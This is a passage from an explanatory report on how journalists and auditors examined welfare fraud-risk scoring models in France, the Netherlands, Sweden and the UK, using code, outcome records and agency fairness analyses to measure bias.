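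The sources agree that the oldest version ran from 2010 to 2014, but they give different end dates for its successor: 2018 in La Quadrature du Net's *CAF*, 2019 or 2020 in the group's court application, and 2020 according to Lighthouse Reports. The discrepancy probably comes from the delay between building a model and using it. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the agency built the next model in 2018 but only began installing it in local offices in late 2019.

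### From coefficients to a score

The journalists concentrated on the 2014 version, the most recent one they could read in full. It is a logistic regression with 33 variables. The code sorts each household into one category per variable, such as "has children" or "no children", and each category has a coefficient between -0.81 and +0.89. If $v_j$ is the household's category for variable $j$ and $c_j(v_j)$ is the coefficient of that category, the raw score $r$ and the risk score $S$ are

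$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{33} c_j(v_j), \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}$$

The raw score can range from -12.89 to 9.83, and the second formula, a sigmoid, turns a raw score of 0 into a risk score of 0.5.

Take an imaginary household, with coefficients invented for the example but within the published range.

| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Recent divorce | +0.7 |
| Low income per person | +0.5 |
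| Child over 18 | +0.4 |
| No change of address | -0.3 |
| The other 29 variables together | -0.7 |
| Raw score | 0.6 |

The risk score is $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or about 0.65. Without the divorce, the raw score would be -0.1 and the risk score 0.48. But if the household had started at a raw score of -3, the same divorce would have raised its risk score only from 0.05 to 0.09. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so a trait changes the risk score most for households already near the middle. The journalists therefore compared traits by their effect on the raw score, and used the risk score to see how close a household came to an investigation.

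The CNAF trained its models on an annual survey in which inspectors check randomly selected households, so its labels avoided the selection problem in Rotterdam's. According to La Quadrature du Net's application, the survey covers 10,500 households.

Under the label used for the model built in 2018, a positive case was a household overpaid by a total of at least €600 over at least six months, whether or not anyone had cheated. Lighthouse Reports describes the threshold as €600 a month, which would make the overpayments at least six times as large, but the CNAF note clearly gives €600 as the total.

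### Scoring invented households

The journalists first looked at each variable separately. High income sharply lowered the score, while having low disposable income, being young, receiving disability benefits and having children, especially children over 18, raised it. Divorce or another declared change in the family had a particularly large effect.

They then combined traits into profiles. For a "struggling parent", for example, they fixed two variables: the household had children, and its income per person was between €577 and €942. They varied everything else to find the lowest raw score, $a$, and the highest, $b$, that such a household could get. The profile's average risk score was the average height of the sigmoid between those two points:

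$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \frac{dr}{1+e^{-r}} = \frac{\ln(1+e^{b})-\ln(1+e^{a})}{b-a}$$

The journalists needed a high-risk threshold to interpret the results, but the code did not contain one. Local offices choose whom to investigate, so the threshold probably differs by region. In the agency's statistics, 89 percent of the people flagged had a score of at least 0.6, so the journalists used 0.6 as an approximate threshold. The approximation is rough because the statistics appear to describe the model in use since 2020, while the profiles came from its predecessor. The statistics also don't include how many people scored above 0.6 without being investigated.

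A family with a stable income had an average score of 0.33 and would have crossed the threshold only if nearly all its other variables were unfavourable. A person who worked while receiving disability benefit had an average score of 0.66, which was already above the threshold. La Quadrature du Net read the same code and also found that combining work with disability benefit was among the strongest influences on the score.

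These averages are useful for comparing profiles, but they are not the average scores of real people. The formula treats every raw score between $a$ and $b$ as equally likely. With no traits fixed, it gives an average of 0.43 across the model's whole range. Real households probably scored much lower. A logistic regression fitted to a representative sample gives an average score equal to the share of positive cases, unless the modellers reweight the sample. In the random checks behind the CNAF's newest model, that share was 18 percent. The 0.66 therefore does not mean that most disabled workers crossed the threshold. In 2021, checks triggered by a high score reached only about 1.9 percent of households, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026).

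The finding about cut-offs depends less on such assumptions. One variable recorded how many months had passed since a recipient last emailed the agency. An email within the past two months lowered the score, a gap of three or four months raised it, and at five months it fell again. The journalists give the example that this variable alone could push someone with a score of 0.52 past 0.6. The raw score would only have to rise from 0.08 to 0.41, so a difference of about 0.33 between two categories is enough. Anyone can verify this from the code, and there is no obvious reason why a four-month gap should indicate higher risk than a five-month one.

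### What the code could not settle

The journalists did not know which traits occur together. Having a child aged 12 to 18 raised the score and being over 34 lowered it, but most parents of teenagers are over 34, so the two effects partly cancel out. In Rotterdam, the leaked training data showed which combinations occurred in real people. In France, the best outside check was a CNAF analysis of investigations in 2015, which found that single-parent families' share of investigations was more than double their share of recipients. This finding fits the profiles, but the analysis covered all investigations, including those that did not start with a score.

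Auditors also could not tell from the code whether the people the model ranked highest made more errors. The agency released only totals for more than 700,000 investigations since 2019. Of the households flagged, 35 percent had to repay money, and in 17 percent of investigations the agency owed money to the recipient. In random checks from 2016 and 2017, about 15 percent of recipients owed money. The years differ, but the gap suggests that the model finds overpayments more often than random selection does. The agency did not break these totals down by group, so outsiders could not calculate false positive rates or predictive parity. Differences by sex and ethnic origin were even harder to test because the model does not contain those variables, so an auditor could not change them and compare the scores.

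The CNAF did not answer the journalists' detailed questions. In a statement, it said its aim was to sort files by complexity rather than to establish a risk score, and that it used its variables "without discriminatory intent". It said the variables had statistical support but gave no evidence. Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that it had never audited a model for bias.

The argument about complexity is stronger than the one about intent. Benefits for people with low and irregular incomes have complicated rules and require frequent declarations, so honest claimants make more mistakes. La Quadrature du Net accepts this, and quotes an agency anti-fraud manager who wrote years before the algorithm that the benefits themselves "generate the risk". The agency thinks a higher risk of error justifies more checks, while its critics object that the state gives poor people the most error-prone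 benefits and then investigates them for the errors. Reading the source code can't settle that disagreement, but it does refute a former director's claim that the algorithm was neutral because "no one can explain why a file is targeted". The model is a logistic regression, so anyone who has the coefficients can explain why a file is targeted.

### The 2026 release

On 15 January 2026 the CNAF put the code of its new model online. Its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), presents this as the first time the code was available on its website. The release covers the variables, their coefficients and how the program combines them.

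The new system consists of two logistic regressions. Since March 2025 the agency has filled in recipients' quarterly income declarations with data from employers and other bodies, which removes many errors. A model with 17 variables scores the months before that change, and another with 11 variables scores the months after it. The final score weights the two by time. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the months before and after the change, $S_1$ and $S_2$ the two scores, and $m$ the number of months in the household's file, a later edition of CNAF's note (2026) gives the formula as

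$$S = \frac{m_1S_1 + m_2S_2}{\min(24,\,m)}$$

For a score calculated at the start of December 2026, most households have three months under the older rules and 21 under the newer ones. A household that scores 0.40 on the older model and 0.20 on the newer one would get a combined score of $(3 \times 0.40 + 21 \times 0.20)/24$, or 0.225. The older model stops affecting the score in March 2027.

The note lists odds ratios. A coefficient $c$ corresponds to an odds ratio of $e^c$, which multiplies the odds of an event, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the event's probability. An outsider can therefore compare two households by multiplying together the ratios for each. The ratios below come from the 17-variable model and describe two invented households. Every variable not shown has a ratio of 1.

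| | Working couple, two young children | Working single parent, one young child |
|---|---|---|
| Work status | 0.8 | 1 |
| Income, relative to the minimum wage | 0.5 (at least double) | 1.1 (0.6 to 1 times) |
| All benefits, per month | 1 (under €200) | 1.5 (€200 to €1,400) |
| In-work benefit, per month | 1 (none) | 2.7 (over €250) |
| Maintenance in income declarations | 1 (does not apply) | 1.9 (none declared) |
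| Product | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The single parent's odds are about 21 times the couple's. The table in the note omits the constant needed to turn these products into scores, so an outsider needs the programs to calculate them. If a household with a ratio of 1 on every variable scored 0.05, the couple would score 0.02 and the single parent 0.31.

The model does not record single parenthood, but a single parent can easily score high through income and benefits. On the maintenance variable, people who declare maintenance payments and people who declare none both get 1.9, and only those to whom the question does not apply get 1. Recipients file these declarations to claim minimum income or in-work benefit, so despite its name, the variable probably mainly marks people who claim one of the two.

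La Quadrature du Net argues that a protected trait with an odds ratio above 1 amounts to direct discrimination. This test is technically weak because an odds ratio compares a category with a reference category that the modeller chose. In the minutes of an ethics working group, CNAF (2025) concluded that the work-status variable does not directly discriminate against single parents, since it mainly picks out couples in which one partner is recorded as not working. Single parents have a ratio of 1 and two-earner couples have 0.8, so on this variable a single parent's odds are 1.25 times those of a two-earner couple. If CNAF had chosen two-earner couples as the reference, the same model would show a ratio of 1.25 for single parents and fail La Quadrature's test.

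The note also lists the share of households in each category that had a large overpayment, based on the 12,000 randomly checked households used to train the model. Outsiders can compare these raw rates with the model's odds ratios.

| Category | With a large overpayment | In the reference category | Odds ratio from these shares | Odds ratio in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit over €250 a month | 42% | 11% | 5.9 | 2.7 |
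| Family allowances over €525 a month | 29% | 19% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Support plan for minimum-income recipients | 30% | 17% | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Large families receive the highest family allowances and have more overpayments than families who receive no allowances. The model still lowers their score for those allowances, because other variables, such as total benefits, already account for their higher risk. Someone who read only the family allowance coefficient could conclude that the model favours large families, even though their overall scores may well be above average.

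Outsiders can also check the agency's description against its code. The CNAF says it removed sex, nationality, address and data on contacts with the agency, and the published variables include none of these. The email variable is also gone, and disability benefits were dropped because they added too little to the prediction. La Quadrature du Net found in the code that a ratio for student children applies only from the age of 16, which the note does not mention. The model still has hard cut-offs, and a household's odds halve once its income reaches twice the minimum wage. Recipients who obtain their own file and score under data protection law could recalculate the score to test whether the published code is the code in use.

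The release still contains no household records, so outsiders cannot use it to see which households get the highest scores and must depend on the agency's own study of them. The release also omits the model that scored households from late 2019 until the end of 2025. La Quadrature du Net, which is challenging the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, requested that model on 28 January 2026 and had received no reply when it filed its brief two days later. La Quadrature du Net (2026) and its allies welcomed the publication in a statement but said that "transparency alone is not enough".

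The agency now defends the model in more detail. It says that it kept a sensitive variable only where benefit rules explain the variable's link to overpayments, that a human decides on every check, and that the model selects fewer than 1 percent of all checks. The last figure is accurate but understates the model's reach, because 92 percent of the agency's 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic corrections from data exchanges. The model selected 46 percent of the checks that inspectors carried out in person. As for human decisions, inspectors check almost all cases with scores in the top 1 percent, according to minutes from the agency's ethics committee quoted in La Quadrature du Net's brief.

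CNAF also argued that random selection would be the only alternative to targeting, but its own monitoring plan includes another, which is to check the households that receive the most money. The agency intends to compare the model with both methods. The results would help show whether the model finds enough additional overpayments to justify its uneven burden.

### A Dutch scorecard with no data behind it

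The Dutch "fraudescorekaart", or fraud scorecard, is a simpler case. It was a spreadsheet and a script that the national employment agency, UWV, made available more than two decades ago. More than a hundred municipalities used it to sort benefit recipients by fraud risk. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how the newsroom obtained both files through freedom-of-information requests, rebuilt the calculation and put an interactive version online.

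Points in the Dutch system depended on factors such as education, working as a taxi driver and living in a "risk neighbourhood". Nobody had validated the calculations externally, no scientific evidence supported the weights, and many of the indicators rested on someone's judgment. Reading the files was therefore enough to establish a serious fault. A strange coefficient in the French model may still reflect a real pattern in thousands of random checks, but the Dutch weights were not based on such data.

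The files did not show how officials had filled in the card for any particular person. Tamara, a benefit recipient in Horst aan de Maas, entered her own details in the reconstruction and got a high score, partly because of her debts. Her history of frequent checks and home visits closely matched the municipality's protocol for high scores, but the journalists could not confirm what the municipality had entered for her.

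Having the calculation also helped the journalists find it elsewhere. Officials phased out the scorecard in 2020 because they worried about how it would look after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Lighthouse Reports, working with the broadcaster VPRO and the newspaper NRC, traced the original developers, who confirmed that another program, DPS-Matrix, used the same calculation. Five municipalities near Utrecht were still using it. After the journalists contacted them, four municipalities said they would stop.

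## Analysing records of who was flagged and what was found: Sweden

Outcome records show whom a model flagged and what happened afterwards, so outsiders can use them to count a model's mistakes without seeing the model. The best-known example is *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the newsroom ProPublica of COMPAS, a score used in US courts for the risk of reoffending. ProPublica's reporters used a public-records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, then searched court records to see who faced a new charge within two years. Among defendants with no new charge, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black people and 23.5 percent of white people as higher risk.

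Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected the finding and the measure behind it. It preferred a form of predictive parity, under which a high rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both sides could be right because the two groups had different rates of recorded reoffending. According to Lighthouse Reports, academics responded to the dispute by listing dozens of statistical definitions of fairness.

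ProPublica could find new criminal charges in court records whatever score a defendant had. Auditors of welfare models usually lack such complete records, because a mistake in a benefit claim is found only if someone checks the claim. Journalists could overcome this problem in Sweden because the agency had checked some claims at random as well as those its model flagged.

### Asking the supervisor

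Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, had used machine learning to score applicants since at least 2013. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet first requested information in October 2021, and the agency refused immediately. According to Lighthouse Reports (2024), the journalists sent dozens of requests, exchanged hundreds of emails with the agency and went to court twice over the next three years. A senior official who had forgotten that one of the reporters was copied in wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" As a test, the journalists asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it replied that these were confidential. The agency would not even reveal whether it trained its models on random samples.

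The journalists then found a 2018 report by ISF, the independent inspectorate that supervises the agency. ISF had tested one of the models and concluded that the model, as then designed, did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the conclusion and questioned whether ISF's tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". When the journalists asked ISF for the data behind the report, ISF released them, although the agency had refused a request for the same dataset.

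ISF had its own copy of the data and could decide for itself whether to release it. It also had less reason than the agency to fear disclosure, since it had already published totals from the data and did not run the model. Auditors elsewhere could likewise ask inspectorates, audit offices or ombudsmen for data. But a supervisor can only release what it has collected. The journalists wanted the same figures for later years, which only the agency could provide, and it refused.

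### Why the random cases mattered

The data cover temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who miss work to care for a sick child. They describe 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and record whether it found a mistake in each application. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. ISF supplied five separate tables, which break the cases down by sex, income, education, birth abroad and "foreign background". Sweden's statistics office counts people as having a foreign background if they or both their parents were born abroad.

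With only the 5,082 flagged cases, the journalists could have calculated the model's precision for each group. They could not have calculated false positive rates, because those depend on how many blameless people there are in each group, including everyone the agency never checked. The random cases provide an estimate. Men made up 43.94 percent of them, so the journalists assumed that men also made up 43.94 percent of the 977,730 applicants in 2017, or about 429,600 people. The share of randomly checked men with no mistake then gave an estimate of how many of those men were blameless. For any group $g$,

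$$\text{blameless people}_g = N \times s_g \times (1-p_g)$$

where $N$ is the number of applicants, $s_g$ the group's share of the random cases, and $p_g$ the share of the group's random cases that contained a mistake. Dividing the group's wrong flags by this number gives its false positive rate. $N$ cancels out when an auditor compares two groups, which is fortunate, because Lighthouse Reports describes the 977,730 sometimes as applicants and sometimes as applications.

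The random sample in Sweden was small, at a thousand cases, but the differences were large. If the model appears 1.5 times as likely to flag women as men in a sample of this size, the margin of error runs from roughly 1.3 to 1.7. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, the journalists resampled the data 10,000 times and counted how often each difference changed direction.

The random cases also let the journalists test a defence they could not test in Rotterdam, that a group might score higher because it makes more mistakes. In the Swedish random sample, women made no more mistakes than men. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), an earlier study of the same benefit based on a randomised experiment in spring 2006, found that 19 percent of women's use was excessive, compared with 28 percent of men's. The study measured the amount of benefit used rather than the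 number of faulty applications, and it is over a decade older than the ISF data, but it gives no reason to check women more often.

### The results on each measure

The table shows how the model treated the first group in each row compared with the second. A value of 2 means the first group's figure was twice as high as the second's.

| Groups compared | Likelihood of being flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
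|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree and a degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

Women, people of foreign background, low earners and people without a degree all came out worse on statistical parity and false positive rates. Precision, the share of flags that were justified, was higher for three of these groups than for their counterparts. Flags on people of foreign background were 1.2 times as likely to be justified as flags on people of Swedish background, and flags on low earners and people without a degree were also more often right. Women came out worse on precision too, as flags on them were less likely to be justified than flags on men.

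An agency that cared only about finding mistakes could therefore cite precision to defend its heavier scrutiny of migrants, but not of women. The finding about women is the strongest in the audit because the model flagged them more often, they made no more mistakes in the random sample, and the flags on them were more often wrong.

The ratios also imply that low earners made mistakes more often than high earners. The model was 2.97 times as likely to flag low earners, and a smaller share of those flags were wrong, so the share of all low earners it wrongly flagged was less than 2.97 times the share for high earners. But the false positive rate, which is the share of blameless people who were flagged, was more than three times as high for low earners. This is possible only if a smaller share of low earners were blameless. The same is probably true of people of foreign background, although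 the rounded figures leave some doubt.

A higher rate of mistakes could justify some additional checks, so the journalists also used a measure that accounts for it. Under this measure, which researchers at the Technical University of Denmark had proposed, a group's share of the people flagged should match its share of the mistakes in a random sample. All four groups made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the mistakes. ISF had used a similar test in 2018. It compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes the model caught, and found that a woman's mistake was more likely to be caught than a man's.

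These two tests are less conclusive than they look for the groups with more mistakes, because the model selected only the applicants with the highest scores. A group with somewhat more mistakes on average may account for a much larger share of the highest-risk applicants, so even well-calibrated scores could fail both tests. That explanation does not work well for women, whose average was no higher.

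The ratios also need to be read alongside the small share of applicants the model selected, about half a percent. If women were 1.5 times as likely as men to be flagged, the model flagged about six in every thousand women and four in every thousand men. The scores therefore did not lead to an investigation for most women who applied, but the unequal odds still mattered for the thousands of people the model selected.

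The model flagged so few applications that it missed nearly everyone's mistakes, which makes the results on missed mistakes easy to misread. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reported that the system was "largely ineffective" at identifying men and rich people who had committed fraud. Lighthouse Reports did find that the model missed mistakes by men and high earners more often. But in a random check behind the agency's own fraud estimates, 20.2 percent of applications contained at least one wrongly paid day. At that rate, about 197,000 of the 977,730 applications would have contained a mistake, and the model's 5,082 flags could have caught at most 2.6 percent of them, even if every flag had been right.

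### The agency's own fairness procedure

After ISF's report, the agency designed a procedure of its own to ensure equal treatment. The journalists obtained a document describing it through a freedom-of-information request. It has three steps:

1. The agency compares a group's share of the random cases with its share of the cases the model selected. The group fails if its share has at least doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency stops there.
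2. For a group that failed, the agency compares its share of the selected cases with its share of the selected cases that contained a mistake. A difference of more than 10 percentage points is a failure.
3. If the group fails again, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

The agency would not share any results, so the journalists applied the first two steps to the 2017 data. Only people with higher education, the group the model favoured, failed the first step, because their share had halved. Every group passed the second step, so the agency could have used the model without changing it.

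Lighthouse Reports objected that the first threshold is far too generous, and the arithmetic supports this. Men made up 44 percent of the random cases, and the model would have failed only if their share of the flagged cases fell to 22 percent. It could therefore have flagged about 3.5 times as many women as men and still passed. Some tolerance is reasonable, because a random sample of about 1,000 can misstate a group's share by around three percentage points, but that does not explain a limit of 30.

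The result also depends on the size of the group. Suppose the model is 2.5 times as likely to flag members of a minority as everyone else. If the minority makes up 10 percent of applicants, it will make up about 22 percent of those flagged, which is more than double its share of applicants, so the model fails. If the minority makes up 25 percent of applicants, it will make up about 45 percent of those flagged. That is less than double, so the model passes, even though each member faces the same extra risk of investigation in both cases.

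The second step has a worse flaw for small groups. If a group makes up 10 percent of the people flagged and every one of those flags is wrong, its share of the justified flags is zero. The two shares differ by 10 percentage points, which the procedure allows. Wrong flags can therefore never cause a group to fail if it makes up 10 percent or less of the people flagged.

The order of the steps also causes a problem. A group that passes the first step never reaches the second, so the agency would not discover if flags on that group were unusually unreliable. Neither step measures how often the model flags blameless people. The journalists also criticised the procedure for ignoring combinations of traits, such as being a woman of foreign background. They could not test combinations themselves, but the agency could, because it has the individual records.

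### The claim that a human makes the final decision

The agency did not dispute the journalists' calculations or methods. Anders Viseth, who oversaw its fraud algorithm, argued that being selected for investigation was not a disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision. The agency also said that its models were more accurate than random selection and that people entitled to benefits received them whether or not the model had flagged them.

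But these investigations could be very intrusive. Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) reports that applicants with the highest scores went automatically to the agency's "control" department, which handles suspected crime, rather than to ordinary caseworkers. The department's investigators could look through people's social media accounts, obtain data from banks and schools, and interview neighbours. Applicants waited for their money during an investigation, and some parents told the journalists they had been unable to pay for essentials.

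An investigation may also affect what people do later. Häkkinen Skans and Johansson (2018), in *Self‐screening Effects of Monitoring*, found that parents whose applications the agency had randomly monitored were less likely to apply for the benefit again in the near future. This may mean that checks deter people from claiming too much, which is what the agency wants, or that honest parents give up money they are owed to avoid another check. Because the finding fits both explanations, it only partly supports the journalists' side.

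The agency's position is also hard to reconcile with its fairness procedure, because there is little reason to check whether the model selects groups equally if selection does not disadvantage anyone. When asked about this, the agency said only that it had considered the procedure "appropriate". It confirmed that it used the procedure but would not say how often.

### What the records could not explain

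The journalists had neither the model's code nor a list of its input variables, so they could measure the unequal treatment but not trace its cause. They did not know whether the model used sex as an input. In Rotterdam, by contrast, they had a working model but no outcome records.

The separate tables made it harder still to look for causes. Because the data identified nobody, the journalists could not match a person in the table on sex with the same person in the table on income. The model strongly favoured high earners, so if women in the data earned less than men, income might explain some or all of the gap between them. Testing this would require comparing women and men with the same income, which the tables did not allow. Engineers could use such an explanation to decide what to change, though it would not help a blameless woman under investigation.

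The data were also seven years old when the journalists published. The model may have improved or worsened after ISF's criticism.

The records also did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes, though the agency's public case for the model rested on fraud. The agency estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) a year in temporary parental benefit, including 800 million that parents had obtained by deliberate cheating. Lighthouse Reports found that the estimate came from random checks in which caseworkers counted wrongly paid days without investigating intent. The agency then classified every application with two or more wrong days as fraud. Nearly a quarter of the faulty applications met this cut-off, while just over 6 percent would have met a cut-off of four days. The agency would not explain why it had chosen two, saying that this would help fraudsters.

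Random checks do not show why people make mistakes. Criminal cases provide weak evidence of intent. The agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit in 2022 and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These figures do not support the agency's estimate, though they do not prove that everyone else was honest, since criminal courts require strong proof.

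### The data protection authority's inquiry

A government committee on privacy described the scoring as "citizen profiling" in 2016, and the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether it was legal in 2020. The government did not immediately change its position after the journalists published their findings in November 2024. In a written answer to parliament (Riksdagen, 2025), a minister assumed that the agency was applying the law correctly.

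On 19 June 2025 the data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into the scoring of applicants for temporary parental benefit. IMY's opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons. IMY asked how the agency selected people for checks, whether it used AI, whose data it processed, how many people this affected and how long it kept their data. It also asked for the agency's data protection impact assessment, if there was one. The agency had refused to answer the journalists' questions, but the law requires it to give IMY the information IMY needs for supervision. IMY planned to ask more specific questions about legality later.

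It never reached that stage. The agency replied on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had withdrawn it a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's two-page *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), dated 18 November, closed the case because the processing IMY had meant to examine had stopped. The decision did not rule on whether the scoring had been lawful, so people the model had wrongly flagged got no official finding they could use.

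The agency gave Computer Weekly two other reasons for stopping. It wanted to assess whether the profile complied with the EU's AI Act, and it had begun receiving data on absences directly from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. The second reason makes sense, because an employer's record can show whether a parent was absent from work, while a risk score only estimates the chance of a mistake. But the AI Act had been in force since August 2024, and the agency withdrew the profile within weeks of IMY's letter, so the inquiry probably influenced at least the timing.

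The withdrawal covered one profile for one benefit. In a May 2025 report to the government, Försäkringskassan (2025) called risk profiles an effective tool against benefit crime. It said it used most of them to check after payment whether people were still entitled to a benefit, and made only limited use of machine learning to develop profiles.

*Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Riksrevisionen, the national audit office, says that the agency screens the indicators in a profile before using it and removes or adjusts those that might discriminate. Because indirect discrimination can be hard to predict in advance, the agency was also developing a method to check for it among the people selected by profiles already in use. ISF had done this kind of analysis eight years earlier using the agency's own records, and the agency still carries out regular random checks that could provide the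 baseline for another.

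## Agencies' own tests and internal papers: the United Kingdom and France

Some benefit agencies test their own models for bias, and outsiders can audit a model by obtaining the results. An agency can run such tests on its full records, which the journalists in Sweden never had. But the agency also decides which groups to compare and what counts as a failure. In the UK, campaigners spent years trying to get information about fraud models from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). In France, the CNAF gave its results to its own ethics committee, whose members include some of the groups suing the CNAF.

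### How the British analysis came out

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance to cover the five-week wait for their first payment. A DWP model scores these requests and refers the riskiest to an official, who approves or refuses them. The department trained the model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Earlier officials' choices may therefore have shaped the model, as they did in Rotterdam.

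The department had refused many freedom-of-information requests about such tools. In July 2022 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, described the model in its report on the department's accounts. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* calls this the first confirmation that the department used machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud. The department's annual report for 2023–24 mentioned a fairness analysis but left out the results.

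At the end of 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the department's 11-page analysis from February 2024. The department had found statistically significant disparities for every trait it analysed (age, disability, marital status and nationality), according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The disparities affected both whom the model referred and how often officials then refused those people's requests. But the department had blacked out which age groups and nationalities came out worse, and whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly singled out. Officials said the redactions would stop people from gaming the system.

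The department had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. It said it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" on these grounds either, because a human made every decision. Human review may limit the harm a biased model does, but it is not evidence that the model is unbiased.

The redactions also made it easy to guess wrong. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* listed people with disabilities among those the model discriminated against. The department later published figures for the following year, which showed that claimants who reported an illness were about a third as likely to be referred as other claimants. Those figures do not support the claim, although illness is not the same as disability and the model may have changed.

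Parliament's Public Accounts Committee drew on the charity's evidence when it concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department then promised to publish its analysis of bias.

### The figures the department published

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The department compared each group with a larger group on its referral rate and on the share of its referrals that were correct. It counted a referral as correct if an official refused the advance. The second measure is therefore the model's precision, as judged by the department's staff.

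| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

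People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as the comparison group. But they made up only 0.1 percent of the data, mostly because few people that age can claim Universal Credit.

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the clearest sign of a fault. The model referred them nearly three times as often, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct. For non-UK nationals, the model failed statistical parity by a wide margin but passed predictive parity, since the difference between 0.97 and 1 was not statistically significant. However, if officials were quicker to refuse foreign nationals, that would make the model look more accurate for that group than it was.

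The department published only ratios, which limits what outsiders can work out. Let $R$ be a group's referral ratio, $T$ its ratio for correct referrals, and $Q$ the share of referrals that were correct in the comparison group. The group's relative chance of being referred and then cleared is

$$R \times \frac{1 - TQ}{1 - Q}$$

The department did not publish $Q$, but the result is larger than $R$ whenever $T$ is below 1. People aged 55 to 65 were therefore more than 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to be referred and then cleared.

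The missing number, the share of referrals that were correct, matters more for couples. The department called their result "good" because both ratios were below 1, which it took as a sign that the model was following the real pattern of fraud. But the model referred couples almost as often as single people, and those referrals were less than a quarter as likely to be correct. If 20 percent of referrals of single claimants were correct, couples were wrongly referred about as often as single people. If half were correct, couples were wrongly referred nearly one and a half times as often. The department's test checks only whether both ratios are on the same side of 1, so it can pass a model that is much less accurate for one group.

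In other respects the department was stricter than the Swedish agency. It described any ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as "notable", whereas the Swedish procedure let a group's share almost double. The department also sends officials some randomly chosen requests that the model rated low-risk, which gives it a random baseline. It could use this baseline to estimate false positive rates for each group, as the journalists did in Sweden, but it published no such estimates.

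### Traits the department did not test

The 2025 analysis covered only one protected characteristic, age. Claimants can answer optional questions about traits such as ethnicity, but the department uses the answers only if at least 70 percent of the relevant group respond. The response rate among people the model had referred was too low. The rule guards against drawing conclusions from people who may differ from those who don't answer. But it left the department with no result on race or sex, and the department still concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination".

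The department also wrote that nationality is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010. That claim is hard to defend, because section 9 of the Act defines race to include nationality. The department had also treated nationality as protected in the 2024 analysis.

Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes more of the department's internal analyses, which the privacy group had obtained. These analyses showed disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness in the advances model and in several pilot tools. The department had tested the advances model several times since at least July 2023, according to Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*. Disparities that recur across tests are unlikely to be due to chance.

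### The department's defence

The department decided to keep using the model and retrain it. It argued that an official reviews every high-risk request without seeing the score or knowing that the model made the referral. Mixing in low-risk requests also makes it harder for staff to assume that every case is suspicious. These practices partly address Computer Weekly's concern that the 2024 analysis did not discuss whether staff trust computer-generated suspicions too readily.

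The department also pointed out that the median delay for a high-risk request was only one day. That figure covers only approved requests, so it leaves out people whose honest requests officials refused. The fairness test counts those people as correct referrals. The department says they can apply for an advance again.

The department also argued that the model was effective. The model found fraud about three times as often as random selection, but this ratio does not show whether most referrals were right. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's most senior official put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. That is small compared with the roughly £800 million the department paid out in advances in 2024–25 alone. The department said that its wider controls had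 indirectly prevented much more fraud, but did not say whether the model had saved more than it cost. The National Audit Office also raised concerns about fairness and transparency in its report for 2024–25, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*.

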